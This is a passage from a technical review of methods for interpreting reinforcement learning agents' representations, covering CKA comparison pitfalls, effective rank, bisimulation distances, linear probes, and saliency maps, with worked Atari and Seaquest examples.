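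The two agents learned very similar representations in most layers, but only the reward-maximising agent solved the task. The other seems to have chosen "down" every time. Averaging CKA over all the layers might have made the agents look nearly the same.

The individual scores were more useful because they were low for only a few layers: the last layer of the critic and the layers that output the variance, or uncertainty, of the encoder and the transition network. When Champion and colleagues inspected the variance layers, they found that the second agent's transition network had low variance only when predicting the result of the action "down". They suggest that the agent had stuck to an action whose results it could predict. CKA worked well here for choosing which layers to inspect, and the explanation came from inspecting them.

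CKA can also compare a network with a description of the environment. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) uses it to measure how closely the layers of a transformer reflect the layout of mazes. The researchers describe the layout using a similarity function with an adjustable setting, $\gamma$, and choose the value that gives the highest overall alignment, which is 0.8 for grid mazes and 0.6 for tree-shaped ones. Choosing $\gamma$ this way makes the scores somewhat optimistic, and the researchers call the measure "likely still imperfect", especially for the tree-shaped mazes.

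### Matching the rows

All these calculations assume that row $i$ of both matrices comes from the same observation. If the rows don't match, the formula still returns a number, which can look convincing.

In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) documents such a mistake in his own work. He trained agents on Procgen, a suite of games with generated levels that includes a version of CoinRun. The agents used two image encoders, IMPALA and a variant called FPN that combines features at several scales. To measure how specific each encoder's representation was to its training levels, he calculated CKA between its outputs for 1,024 observations from training levels and its outputs for 1,024 from new levels. The observations were not paired, so row 1 of one matrix had nothing to do with row 1 of the other.

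The scores were still 13 to 86 standard deviations above those he got by shuffling the rows. To find out why, he compared observations from training levels with other observations from training levels, and repeated both comparisons with the rows of one side shuffled. The table gives the results for one game, FruitBot, with 512 rows.

| Rows compared | IMPALA | FPN |
|---|---|---|
| Training and new levels, same time step | 0.259 | 0.081 |
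| Training and training levels, same time step | 0.251 | 0.097 |
| Training and new levels, shuffled | 0.040 | 0.015 |
| Training and training levels, shuffled | 0.039 | 0.014 |

Taking the second set from new levels changed the score little, but matching the rows in time changed it a lot. Observations from the same moment in two episodes evidently have enough in common to raise the score. Keshari concludes that the comparison does not measure how specific a representation is to the training levels. His result also means that shuffling rows is too weak a control for recordings of play, because it destroys the order in time as well as any other correspondence between the rows.

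### The score that chance produces

Even shuffled rows do not give a CKA of zero. The expected score depends on how many directions each representation uses, which one can measure with the participation ratio. If $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ are the variances along the principal components,

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Equal variance in $k$ directions gives a ratio of $k$, and a single dominant direction gives a ratio near 1.

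The numerator of CKA equals $\sum_{ij} K_{ij} L_{ij}$. The entries of a centred Gram matrix add up to zero, and it follows that the average of this sum over all shuffles is $\mathrm{tr}(K)\,\mathrm{tr}(L)/(n-1)$, where the trace $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. Dividing by the norms gives the formula that Keshari uses:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CKA}] = \frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_X \, \mathrm{PR}_Y}}{n-1}$$

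The score expected by chance can be large. In the diver example, agent A has a participation ratio of 1 and agent B, before any scaling, has a ratio of 2, so with four states the average score from chance alone is $\sqrt{2}/3 \approx 0.47$. Two-thirds of shuffles reproduce the original score of 0.71, so four states are far too few to tell whether A and B are related. If two networks each had a participation ratio of 50, the average chance score would be about 0.10 with 512 observations and 0.01 with 5,000.

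For FruitBot, Keshari reports that IMPALA's representation uses more directions than FPN's (participation ratios of 22.6 and 7.4), which gives IMPALA a higher chance-level score. With 1,024 rows, IMPALA's uncorrected score was 3.44 times FPN's. Dividing each score by its own chance level reduced that factor to 1.14, with a range of 0.95 to 1.48 across three training runs. Nearly all the apparent difference between the architectures therefore came from the number of directions they used.

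These ratios compare two invalid scores, one for each encoder, so they don't measure how similar IMPALA and FPN are. To measure that, one would show both encoders the same observations. Keshari also calculated this similarity and confirms that the pairing is correct, but draws no conclusions from it.

Even with correctly paired rows, two trained networks might be similar only because both pass on information from the screen. The controls that help with t-SNE maps, an untrained network and the raw pixels, would also help here. If each trained network's CKA with either control is close to its CKA with the other trained network, the score is little evidence that the two agents learned the same thing.

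### Whose play supplies the observations?

A CKA score compares two networks on a particular set of observations, and it can change greatly with the choice of observations. Suppose oxygen is low in half the states that agents A and B see, and a diver is equally likely to be aboard at either oxygen level. The table shows the CKA of the original pair, with B's diver unit at its normal strength.

| States with a diver aboard | CKA of A and B |
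|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.94 |
| 50% | 0.71 |

If the recording comes from an agent that never picks up divers, B's diver unit outputs the same value in every row, and subtracting the mean removes it. The two networks then look identical because the recording lacks the states in which they differ.

It makes sense to calculate the similarity score for agents A and B on each agent's play separately and on an equal mixture of the two. If all three scores are high, the networks are similar wherever either agent goes, at least in their strongest features. If the score is high on A's play and low on B's, the states that only B visits are worth examining. Human play or random starting positions would test a wider range of states, although some might be irrelevant to both agents. This recommendation follows from the score's formula, and I expect few papers report all three scores.

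Recurrent agents would need the same whole sequence of views, as in Liu and Borisyuk's replay, and not only the same individual frames.

### Following one agent through training

CKA can also compare a network with earlier versions of itself. The Atari Zoo would suit this, since for five of its seven algorithms it includes copies saved after one, two, four, six and ten hours of training. One could pass the same observations through every copy and tabulate the CKA score for each pair. A sudden drop between neighbouring copies would show when the representation changed most.

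The observations have to be the same for every network being compared, because otherwise a change in the agent's behaviour would look like a change in its representation. But observations collected early in training will include few of the states that a skilled agent reaches, and those collected late will include few that a novice agent sees, so a mixture of both seems the best compromise.

Within a single run, a researcher can also compare copies unit by unit, because each unit keeps its identity from one copy to the next. This would help with the scaling problem by showing whether a low score came from one unit growing stronger or from many units changing what they respond to.

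### Counting the directions in use

A simpler way to follow training is to count the independent directions that the activation vectors use to a notable degree. Papers call this count the effective rank but define it in different ways. The calculations start from the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ of the activation matrix, which measure its extent along perpendicular directions. For a centred matrix, $\sigma_i^2$ is proportional to the variance $\lambda_i$.

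Kumar and colleagues, in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), used a version that counts the largest singular values needed to reach a given share of their sum, usually 99%:

$$\mathrm{srank}_\delta = \min\left\{k : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma_i}{\sum_i \sigma_i} \ge 1 - \delta\right\}, \qquad \delta = 0.01$$

Another version uses the entropy of the normalised singular values. Tommaselli, Godoy and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Phase*, define it, apart from small constants that keep the calculation stable, as

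$$\mathrm{erank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

The participation ratio squares the singular values, so it gives weak directions much less weight. The three measures can disagree enormously:

| Singular values | 99% rule | Entropy version | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 (agent B) | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 6 and 2 (B with a stronger diver unit) | 2 | 1.75 | 1.2 |
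| one of 100 and 99 of 1 | 99 | 20 | 1.02 |

Ranks from different papers can be compared only if the papers use the same definition of rank, the same number of observations and the same treatment of the column means.

A high rank is not obviously desirable, either. A hidden layer with a rank of 18 could compute all of Seaquest's Q-values exactly. The usual argument against a low rank is that a DQN's targets keep changing, and a network whose activations vary in only a few directions may be less able to fit new ones.

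### Does a low rank predict failure?

Kumar and colleagues found that the effective rank of Q-networks fell during training and that this fall was "strongly" associated with poor performance. When agents learned from a fixed set of recorded Atari play, the rank collapsed even with four times as much data. When agents collected their own data, more training updates led to earlier collapse and poor performance. These findings made rank a popular measure of a network's health, but the association does not establish that low rank caused the poor performance. *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2022 paper by Gulcehre and colleagues found that rank tracked performance poorly in agents trained on recorded data.

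Rank does not always fall, either. In *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a DQN with a hidden layer of 128 units learned a simplified version of Breakout. By the 99% rule, its rank started at about 107, which is hard to call a collapse, and rose to about 119 over 40 million steps. An agent trained with the paper's method reached a high rank much sooner and learned faster, mostly in the same period. The researchers acknowledge that they can't establish causality.

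Training with many updates per step of play is a harder test because it strains the network more. *R2R2* (2026) monitors rank in agents that control a simulated human body, with 20 updates per step. The standard agent's rank collapsed, but a method that discourages redundant features prevented this. The result is weak evidence about ordinary training because the researchers chose this extreme setting to make the difference as clear as possible, in an environment where their method had already done well.

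In the most detailed test, from September 2026, Bu and colleagues trained 612 agents on simulated walking and running bodies, with 2 to 16 updates per step. They deliberately used wide critics without normalisation, which are prone to exploding value estimates. A program stopped any run whose critic loss or Q-values grew too large.

The critics trained on HalfCheetah lost much of their rank at every update rate, and more than three quarters of their units became dormant (hardly responding to any input). Yet the program never had to stop one of these runs, and the agents kept improving even at 16 updates per step. Low rank did not stop the agents from learning, but it may still have hurt performance, since periodically resetting the critic gave better results in all six paired runs.

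Bu and colleagues then tested which early measurements predicted that a run would diverge. They took the measurements after 15,000 steps of play and used them to predict whether the program would stop the run by step 80,000. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a measure ranks a diverging run higher than a non-diverging one. An area of 0.5 is no better than chance.

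| Measure at step 15,000 | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Early growth of Q-values | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Fall in rank since learning began | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Share of dormant units | 0.38 | 0.37 |

A fall in rank was about as good a warning of divergence as growing Q-values. However, rank often drops sharply when learning begins, and in HalfCheetah this happened without any divergence. The useful warning was a further fall from the highest rank reached after this initial drop.

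Bu and colleagues recorded 24 runs more closely and detected a fall in rank in 14 of them. In those 14, the fall began at about the same time as the growth in Q-values, typically about 500 steps later. This fits the idea that both are symptoms of the same instability, and gives little support to the claim that lost rank causes the divergence.

An early drop in rank may even be a normal part of learning. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that effective rank fell sharply in image classifiers as they trained, and fell further in larger networks. The researchers think the networks were learning simpler features that help them generalise. The result may not carry over to agents, because this version of effective rank also depends on the size of the weights, and a classifier's targets don't change during training. It is still a good reason not to assume that every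 fall in rank is damage.

Comparing ranks between architectures is even less informative. Tommaselli and colleagues trained walking robots with ordinary networks and with SimBa, a design that adds normalisation and shortcuts between layers. SimBa's features had a higher effective rank on all three robots, by about 22, 17 and 24 dimensions, but the two designs earned comparable rewards. SimBa's movements were smoother, with up to half the joint jitter, but rank and architecture changed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

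A single rank can also hide differences between situations. Tommaselli and colleagues calculated the effective rank of the policy's Jacobian, a table of how strongly each action responds to each input. For the Spot robot, the average rank over all states was almost the same for SimBa (9.77) and the ordinary networks (9.85). But SimBa's rank was 1.36 higher in states with at most one foot on the ground than in states with three or four, while the difference for the ordinary networks was only 0.11.

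The best way to find out whether rank matters is to change it deliberately. *Relational Spatial Alignment for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) does this for robot policies that take camera images and written instructions. The researchers added a penalty to the training objective whenever the entropy of the singular values fell below its original level, which raised both the rank and the success rate. For a model with a higher rank, they instead added the term

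$$\gamma\,(H(Z) - H^*)^2$$

where $H(Z)$ is the entropy of the features, $H^*$ is a lower target and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The rank fell, and so did the success rate.

This is better evidence of a causal effect than any of the correlations. But a penalty that changes the rank also changes which features the network learns, and either change could have caused the result. It is also unclear whether these robot policies were trained with reinforcement learning, so someone would need to repeat the experiment on an agent such as a DQN.

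## Testing a representation against the structure of the task

Two networks can have a CKA of 1 even though neither encodes whether a diver is aboard. CKA only compares networks with each other, and a map or an effective rank describes only one network, so none of them can show that a representation is correct. Testing correctness requires a standard from outside the network. One option is to use the rules of the task to calculate how much the possible futures of two states differ. Another is to take facts about the true state from the simulator, such as the submarine's position, and check whether the activation vectors encode them.

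### Bisimulation distance

The idea of comparing states by their consequences comes from formal verification, the mathematical checking of computer systems. *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently* (2024) traces it to a 1989 theory by Larsen and Skou. Two states are bisimilar if each action earns the same expected reward in both and leads to bisimilar states with the same probabilities.

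Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a paper that first appeared in 2004, argue that this test is too strict. If an action scores a point with probability 0.50 in one state and 0.51 in another, the two states fail the test as completely as any other pair. They replaced the test with a distance. *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives it in this form:

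$$d(x,y) = \max_a \Big( |r_x^a - r_y^a| + \gamma\, W_d(P_x^a, P_y^a) \Big)$$

Here $r_x^a$ is the expected reward for action $a$ in state $x$, and $P_x^a$ is the probability distribution over next states. The maximum selects the action for which $x$ and $y$ differ most.

The transport distance $W_d$ is the smallest total distance, weighted by probability, needed to turn one set of probabilities into the other. Moving probability $p$ from state A to state B adds $p \cdot d(A,B)$ to the total. Suppose an action always leads from $x$ to A, but from $y$ it leads to A with probability 0.9 and to B with probability 0.1. Then a probability of 0.1 has to move from A to B, so $W_d$ is $0.1 \cdot d(A,B)$.

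The unknown distance $d$ appears on both sides of the equation. To solve it, one starts with a distance of zero for every pair and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round reduces the remaining error to at most $\gamma$ times its previous value, so the distances converge to a single solution.

Suppose two Seaquest screens are identical except that one shows six divers aboard and the other five, and the submarine needs 20 steps to surface. With six divers it earns the bonus, which training clips to 1, and with five it earns nothing. If the states differ in no other way, their distance at the moment of surfacing is 1. One step earlier the rewards are equal, so only the transport term is left and the distance is 0.99. Twenty steps earlier it is

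$$d(x,y) = 0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$$

The images play no part in the calculation, so the distance is 0.82 however alike they look.

The figure depends on the scale. Ferns and colleagues suggest multiplying the reward difference by $1-\gamma$, as *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) also does, which keeps every distance between 0 and 1 when the rewards lie in that range. The diver then contributes only 0.0082. The largest possible distance on the original scale is 100, so the distance between the two screens is less than 1% of the maximum on either scale. A bisimulation distance is informative only when compared with the distances between other pairs.

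The distance also limits how much the best achievable values of two states can differ:

$$|V^*(x) - V^*(y)| \le d(x,y)$$

This inequality concerns the true optimal values, whereas the similar one for a DQN's hidden layer concerned the network's own estimates and holds even for random weights. The converse is false, since states with equal optimal values can be far apart. For example, if moving left earns a reward of 1 in one state and moving right earns it in the other, both states have the same optimal value, but their rewards for moving left differ by 1.

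### The version for a fixed policy

The maximum includes actions that a competent agent would never take. Another version follows one policy $\pi$ instead:

$$d^\pi(x,y) = |r_x^\pi - r_y^\pi| + \gamma\, W_{d^\pi}(P_x^\pi, P_y^\pi)$$

The rewards and next-state probabilities are now averages over the actions that $\pi$ chooses. For an agent that never surfaces, the distance between the screens with five and six divers is 0, because the agent never gets a reward for the sixth diver.

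This version suits questions about a particular agent, but it also reflects the agent's quirks. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, point out that it may separate observations that differ only in irrelevant detail, even when the policy is optimal. For example, an agent might choose between two equally good routes according to the clouds in the background. If the routes give rewards at different times, the distance between two observations that lead to different routes will be above zero, even though only the clouds differ.

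### An odd ideal for continuous play

Both versions are very sensitive to timing. Suppose a ball in Breakout will hit a brick in 20 steps whatever the agent does, earning a reward of 1, and no other reward will follow. In the state one step earlier, the hit was 21 steps away. The rewards from these two states differ at steps 20 and 21, so the distance between them is $0.99^{20} + 0.99^{21} \approx 1.63$. A state in which the ball never hits anything is closer to both, at distances of about 0.82 and 0.81.

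By this standard, two consecutive moments of the same flight should be about twice as far apart as either is from a miss, although their values differ by less than 0.01. A network that gives consecutive frames similar activation vectors will score badly on such pairs, even though that similarity does not seem to be a fault.

The example also shows that ordinary distances between activation vectors can't always match bisimulation distances. Among any three moments of the flight, the bisimulation distance between each pair is exactly the sum of their distances to the miss. To match this, the vector for the miss would have to lie on a straight line between the vectors of every pair, which is impossible with three points. These consequences of the formula are a reason to treat bisimulation distance as one possible standard for a good representation, not as the definition of one.

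### Scoring a DQN against the distance

Albers, Suau de Castro and Oliehoek (2021), in *Using Bisimulation Metrics to Analyze and Evaluate Latent State Representations*, used bisimulation distance to score a network layer. For every pair of states, they calculated the bisimulation distance and the ordinary distance between the two activation vectors, then correlated the two sets of distances. They call a representation with a correlation of 1 ideal, because it makes only the distinctions needed to predict the next reward and state.

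The main test used a 3×3 grid in which a DQN could move forward or rotate and earned a reward for reaching the centre. Each observation also included an irrelevant number with five possible values, so every real state appeared in five equivalent versions.

During training, the network first separated states by immediate reward, then by rewards further ahead. The correlation with bisimulation distance rose in this period but never reached 1, and it later fell while the layer came to group states by their Q-values. Albers and colleagues report similar learning processes on a 5×5 grid, on FrozenLake (a standard 8×8 grid task) and in a partially observable hallway, and refer to Albers's master's thesis for details.

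The score fell as the agent converged on the optimal policy, so a low score is compatible with perfect play. A DQN is trained only to output correct Q-values, and its objective does not reward separating states that have the same Q-values.

To test whether a higher score is useful, the researchers added a training objective that pushed distances between activation vectors towards the bisimulation distances. In a network with 10 hidden units, the final correlation was 0.98 with the extra objective and 0.11 without it, compared with 0.015 for the raw input. Networks trained with the objective usually chose better actions when the irrelevant number took new values, but did worse when it was extremely large. When the researchers changed the rules of the grid and retrained only the output layer, the extra objective helped all but the smallest networks.

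Albers and colleagues also calculated how far apart the grid's states would be on average in two idealised representations:

| Representation | Same best action | Different best action |
|---|---|---|
| Distances proportional to bisimulation distance | 0.141 | 0.144 |
| Distances proportional to differences in Q-values | 0.175 | 0.333 |

The bisimulation ideal barely separates states by best action, whereas Guillet and colleagues propose that a good representation should group states with the same best action. Cleaner clusters by action could therefore count as an improvement by their standard and a defect by the bisimulation standard.

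### The cost of exact distances

Calculating the distance requires the expected reward and the transition probabilities for every state and action. A researcher can write these down for a 3×3 grid but not for most tasks that call for deep reinforcement learning.

The computation also grows very quickly with the number of states. Each round requires solving one transport problem for every action and every pair of states. With $\gamma = 0.99$, reducing the error to 0.01 on the 0-to-1 scale takes 459 rounds. For 120,000 states and 18 actions, this means about 60 trillion transport problems. *Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) gives a worst-case time proportional to $|S|^3 \log |S|$ for each problem, where $|S|$ is the number of states. Doubling the number of states would therefore multiply the total worst-case work by more than 32.

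In a deterministic game, each transport problem reduces to looking up the distance between two successors. But the table must then include each state's successor under every action, and the successors of those states in turn. The title of the 2024 paper on optimal transport claims that efficient computation is possible, but even a fast algorithm would need the dynamics as input.

Luo and colleagues describe exact distances as nearly out of reach in large state or action spaces and use a cheaper test. In their simulated control tasks, they know which part of an observation is irrelevant noise, such as a video playing behind the robot. They can therefore make pairs of observations that show the same true state with different noise, and a good encoder should bring these pairs together. If Pos is the average distance within such pairs and Neg the average distance between random observations,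 the denoising factor is

$$\mathrm{DF} = \frac{\mathrm{Neg} - \mathrm{Pos}}{\mathrm{Neg} + \mathrm{Pos}}$$

Average distances of 1 and 4 give a factor of 0.6. A perfect encoder has a factor of 1, but so does an encoder that records the oxygen level and discards everything else, including the divers. The factor measures how well an encoder filters out noise but not how much of the relevant state it keeps.

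Luo and colleagues compared, across 370 combinations of task and noise, five methods that train encoders to approximate bisimulation-like distances. Encoders trained on the distance objective alone filtered out some noise, but less than encoders trained only to predict their own next representation. Much of the earlier methods' success seems to have come from this prediction objective and from normalisation layers. An agent's good performance after training with these methods is therefore weak evidence that its representation follows bisimulation distance.

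### Linear probes

A linear probe tests a representation against a single known quantity. The researcher freezes the network, records activation vectors and trains a linear classifier to predict the quantity from them. For a variable with several possible values, the probe picks

$$\hat c = \arg\max_c \,(u_c \cdot h(o) + k_c)$$

where only the vectors $u_c$ and constants $k_c$ are trained. The researcher then measures its accuracy on observations that it did not see in training.

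In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) supplied the missing labels for 22 Atari games. They used annotated versions of the games' code to find which bytes of the console's memory store each variable. For Seaquest this gave 18 variables, including the oxygen meter and the position of the torpedo. A program can now label every frame, which replaces much of the manual work that Zahavy and colleagues did to extract features from the screen.

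Anand and colleagues trained each probe on 35,000 frames and tested it on 10,000 others. The table gives average F1 scores on frames from random play. "Small objects" include balls and missiles, and "displays" covers scores, clocks, lives and meters.

| Source of the representation | All variables | Small objects | Displays | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (always guess the commonest value) | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
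| Untrained network | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| ST-DIM, the paper's own method | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Network trained on the labels | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.85 |

In Seaquest, an untrained network scores halfway between guessing and the network trained on the labels, because its random filters preserve much of the picture. A probe with an F1 of 0.6 on a trained Seaquest network would look impressive compared with the guessing baseline but would show almost nothing about learning.

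The autoencoder did slightly worse than the untrained network. Anand and colleagues suggest that a model trained to reproduce every pixel is penalised little for omitting an object that covers only a few. This is another reason for caution about Pandev's maps and the picture chains by Takagi and colleagues, which both rely on this kind of autoencoder.

Averages can also hide large differences between variables. In Boxing, one trained encoder scored 0.81 for the clock but only 0.13 for the player's horizontal position.

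These networks learned from recorded frames and were not part of a reinforcement learning agent. The trained agent in the study only supplied some of the recordings. The scores therefore don't measure what a DQN encodes, but the labels and baselines would work just as well for testing its 512-unit layer.

### Control tasks

Another danger is that the probe memorises its training labels. A linear classifier with 512 inputs can usually separate any 513 vectors into two groups, even if the labels are arbitrary. If a researcher thinned an Atari Zoo recording to 55 rows, a probe could fit any labels on its training rows.

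A control task measures this by giving the probe meaningless labels. For a recording of play, one could assign a random label to each ten-second stretch, train the probe on some frames from every stretch and test it on the rest. High accuracy would show that the probe can recognise a stretch from frames close in time, and the same ability could inflate its score for a real variable that changes slowly, such as oxygen. Anand and colleagues removed duplicates between training and test frames, but testing on separate games would be safer. The ten-second version is a suggestion based on how play is recorded, not an established procedure for agents.

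### What a probe can and cannot establish

A successful probe shows that a layer contains information, but not that the agent uses it. Suppose unit 7 of a DQN's last hidden layer is 1 when a diver is aboard and 0 otherwise, but every action's weight on that unit is zero. A probe could detect perfectly whether a diver is aboard, yet changing the unit's value would leave all 18 Q-values unchanged. The untrained networks above are an extreme case, because probes can read a lot of information from them even though they haven't been trained to use any of it. Showing that an agent uses information requires intervening on the network.

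A failed linear probe doesn't show that the information is absent, either. Let $o$ be 1 for high oxygen and −1 for low, let $g$ be 1 with a diver and −1 without, and suppose two units output $o$ and $o \cdot g$:

| Oxygen | Diver | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | yes | 1 | 1 |
| high | no | 1 | −1 |
| low | yes | −1 | −1 |
| low | no | −1 | 1 |

No straight line separates the "yes" rows from the "no" rows, so a linear probe for the diver classifies at most three of the four rows correctly. Multiplying the two units recovers the diver exactly, and a later layer could learn to do something similar.

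A more flexible probe would find the diver, but its success would be weaker evidence about the network, because a strong enough probe could compute the answer from the raw pixels.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a computer program, learned to play chess at a superhuman level by playing against itself. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports that probes could accurately predict many human chess concepts from its activations, although it had never seen a human game. The network's input describes the whole board, so it already contains, in some form, any concept that depends only on the position. The result is still informative because many concepts became predictable during training, at around the same time as the program's knowledge of openings developed rapidly. The board input and the architecture stayed the same throughout, so they can't explain that change.

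Probes like these only find concepts that somebody thought to label. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) searched AlphaZero for unfamiliar concepts, represented as directions in activation space that involve only a few units. The researchers kept those that they could teach to another program and that looked novel in a comparison of AlphaZero's games with human games. Four leading grandmasters then studied puzzles based on these concepts. Four people are a small sample, but the test with the second program doesn't depend on human judgement.

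### Bayes-optimal beliefs

For some small tasks, mathematics supplies the ideal representation. Suppose a tiger is behind one of two doors and a treasure behind the other. Opening the wrong door costs 100, the treasure is worth 10, and the agent can pay 1 to listen for a clue. All it needs to remember is its belief, the probability that the tiger is on the left. If clues are right 80% of the time and the tiger stays put, one clue for "left" raises the belief from 0.5 to 0.8, and a second raises it to

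$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.8}{0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2} \approx 0.94$$

A "left" followed by a "right" brings it back to 0.5, so an ideal memory would be in the same state after these two clues as before any clues.

Meta-learning agents train on many related tasks and adapt to a new one through memory, without changing their weights. In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) compared these agents' memories with Bayes-optimal beliefs. They trained one mapping from the agent's activations to the Bayes-optimal belief and another from the belief back to the activations. They then measured each mapping's error and how much return changed when the mapped state replaced the original.

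The probe that maps activations to beliefs is flexible enough that, in a simple gambling task, it had a low error even for untrained recurrent layers. The activations of a random recurrent network mix information about everything that has happened, and a powerful mapping can recover the belief from them.

The reverse mapping, from belief to memory, is a better test of compactness. If the agent's memory after "left, right" differs from its memory after "right, left", the belief, which is 0.5 in both cases, can't determine which memory the agent has. Agents trained on reward alone had large errors in this direction, even when they played almost optimally. Agents that also learned to predict the next observation and reward through a narrow layer came closer to the ideal in both directions.

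A large reverse error means that the memory contains more than the agent needs, which isn't necessarily harmful. There is some evidence that compactness helps. The researchers trained agents on a version in which the tiger moves and clues are 70% reliable, then tested them with 80% reliable clues. The predictive agents had an average return of −15.9, compared with −25.6 for the others. But the predictive agents also had a different training objective, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of compactness.

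### Maze structure

A maze with a known layout provides a similar standard. *From Memories to Maps*, whose alignment scores for whole layers came up in the discussion of CKA, also used linear probes. Its transformer received a record of exploration it had not done itself and had to choose the next move towards a reward. The transformer was trained on examples of optimal actions, so the results may not carry over to agents that learn by trial and error.

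These probes are a harder test than those for Atari. The network receives each location as a list of ten random numbers, which are new in every test maze. Nearby locations have somewhat similar numbers, but the numbers don't give the coordinates. In a 5×5 grid, a probe trained on some mazes could read the position in others from the second layer, with a total error of less than one square. The network had evidently worked out the layout from the record.

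The researchers also probed for the value of each location and could decode it accurately in the grid. The probe did better when they defined value using the straight-line distance to the goal instead of the number of moves. They concluded that the network represents the geometry of the grid, and that value is readable only because it depends on distance. In branching mazes, where geometry helps less, a probe could read value only within two or three steps of the reward.

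The result shows why rival labels should be tested. When two quantities rise and fall together, a probe for either will succeed, and only a comparison can suggest which quantity the network encodes.

### Information that should be absent

Probes can also test for information that a good representation would leave out. If two observations differ only in an irrelevant background, their bisimulation distance is zero, so a successful probe for the background counts against the encoder.

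*Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling* (Xie, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to models that infer from video a code for the action between two frames. The videos showed simulated bodies moving in front of unrelated footage. In LAPO, a model that predicts pixels, the code was supposed to describe the body's action, but a linear probe on it recovered up to 79% of the variance in the spatial pattern of background change.

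The researchers then changed one factor at a time. They also checked how often the nearest neighbour in the representation of a frame with a new background was among the 1% of frames with the most similar pose. The table gives averages over four bodies.

| Model | Pose matches | Share of response due to background motion | Change when only the body is recoloured |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAPO, predicts pixels | 18% | 0.76 | 0.02 |
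| LAOM, predicts learned features | 40% | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| MaskLAM, reconstructs only the body | 49% | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| The paper's own method | 63% | 0.09 | 0.01 |

LAPO hardly reacted to a change in the body's colour but was by far the worst at matching poses. A representation can therefore ignore an irrelevant factor and still lack relevant information, so the pose test is needed as well. These models learned from video without rewards, so the figures don't show how much background an agent trained by reinforcement learning would retain. The same tests would work on such an agent wherever a simulator can change the background without changing the true state.

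## Attributing an agent's outputs to pixels and hidden features

Unlike probes, attribution methods start from the agent's output. The researcher picks one number that the network computes for a frame, such as the value estimate, and traces it back to the pixels or hidden units that influenced it. The result is usually a heat map over the frame. Researchers often say the agent "attends to" the bright areas, a convenient shorthand that is easy to take too literally.

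### Gradient saliency

The simplest map shows how much an output would change if each pixel became very slightly brighter. For the value estimate $V$ and the brightness $x_p$ of pixel $p$, the saliency is

$$S_p = \left|\frac{\partial V}{\partial x_p}\right|$$

A DQN's output layer is linear, so the gradient of one action's Q-value is

$$\frac{\partial Q(o,a)}{\partial x_p} = w_a \cdot \frac{\partial h(o)}{\partial x_p}$$

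One backward pass computes this number for all 28,224 inputs. These gradients form the Jacobian, so papers often call the result a Jacobian saliency map.

Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) used such maps in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* to illustrate a Q-network that splits into two streams after its convolutional layers. One stream outputs a single value and the other an advantage for each of the $n$ actions. The network combines them as

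$$Q(o,a) = V(o) + \left(A(o,a) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{a'} A(o,a')\right)$$

Their example comes from Enduro, a racing game. In a frame with no cars immediately ahead, the value stream was sensitive to the score and the road, especially the horizon where new cars appear, while the advantage stream hardly responded to the image. In a frame with a car directly in front, the advantage stream responded too. This makes sense, since steering matters most when there is a car to avoid, but two frames from one game aren't enough to establish a general pattern.

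The formula also affects what these maps mean. Averaging both sides over all actions cancels the bracket, so the value stream outputs the average Q-value over all actions, including bad ones, rather than the value of the best one. A pixel that raises every advantage equally will appear in the advantage stream's gradient, even though subtracting the mean advantage removes that increase from the Q-values.

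Zahavy and colleagues computed gradient maps for their DQNs and displayed them with the game frames. Citing maps from several games, they argued that the network bases its estimates partly on the pixels of the displayed score. In Breakout, the second screen differs from the first only in the score, so an agent that has overfitted to those pixels might play it badly. The idea is plausible because the score on the first screen is a good guide to how many bricks are left. Zahavy and colleagues suggested training an agent that never sees the score. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019), a critical survey of saliency maps, lists the claim as one that no experiment supports.

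A gradient describes only very small changes, which can make an important feature invisible. Suppose the value depends on the strength $x$ of some visual cue as

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$$

The value rises until $x = 1$ and then stays constant. At $x = 3$ the gradient is zero, so the map is blank, even though removing the cue would lower the value from 1 to 0.

### Blurring part of the screen

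Removing the cue and measuring the change avoids this problem. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) took this route in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* because they found gradient maps hard to interpret. Moving an image along its gradient, they argue, tends to produce a picture unlike any real one. Covering a patch with a grey square has a similar drawback, since it adds edges and a colour that the game never shows. They blurred the patch instead:

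$$I' = I \odot (1 - M) + B(I) \odot M$$

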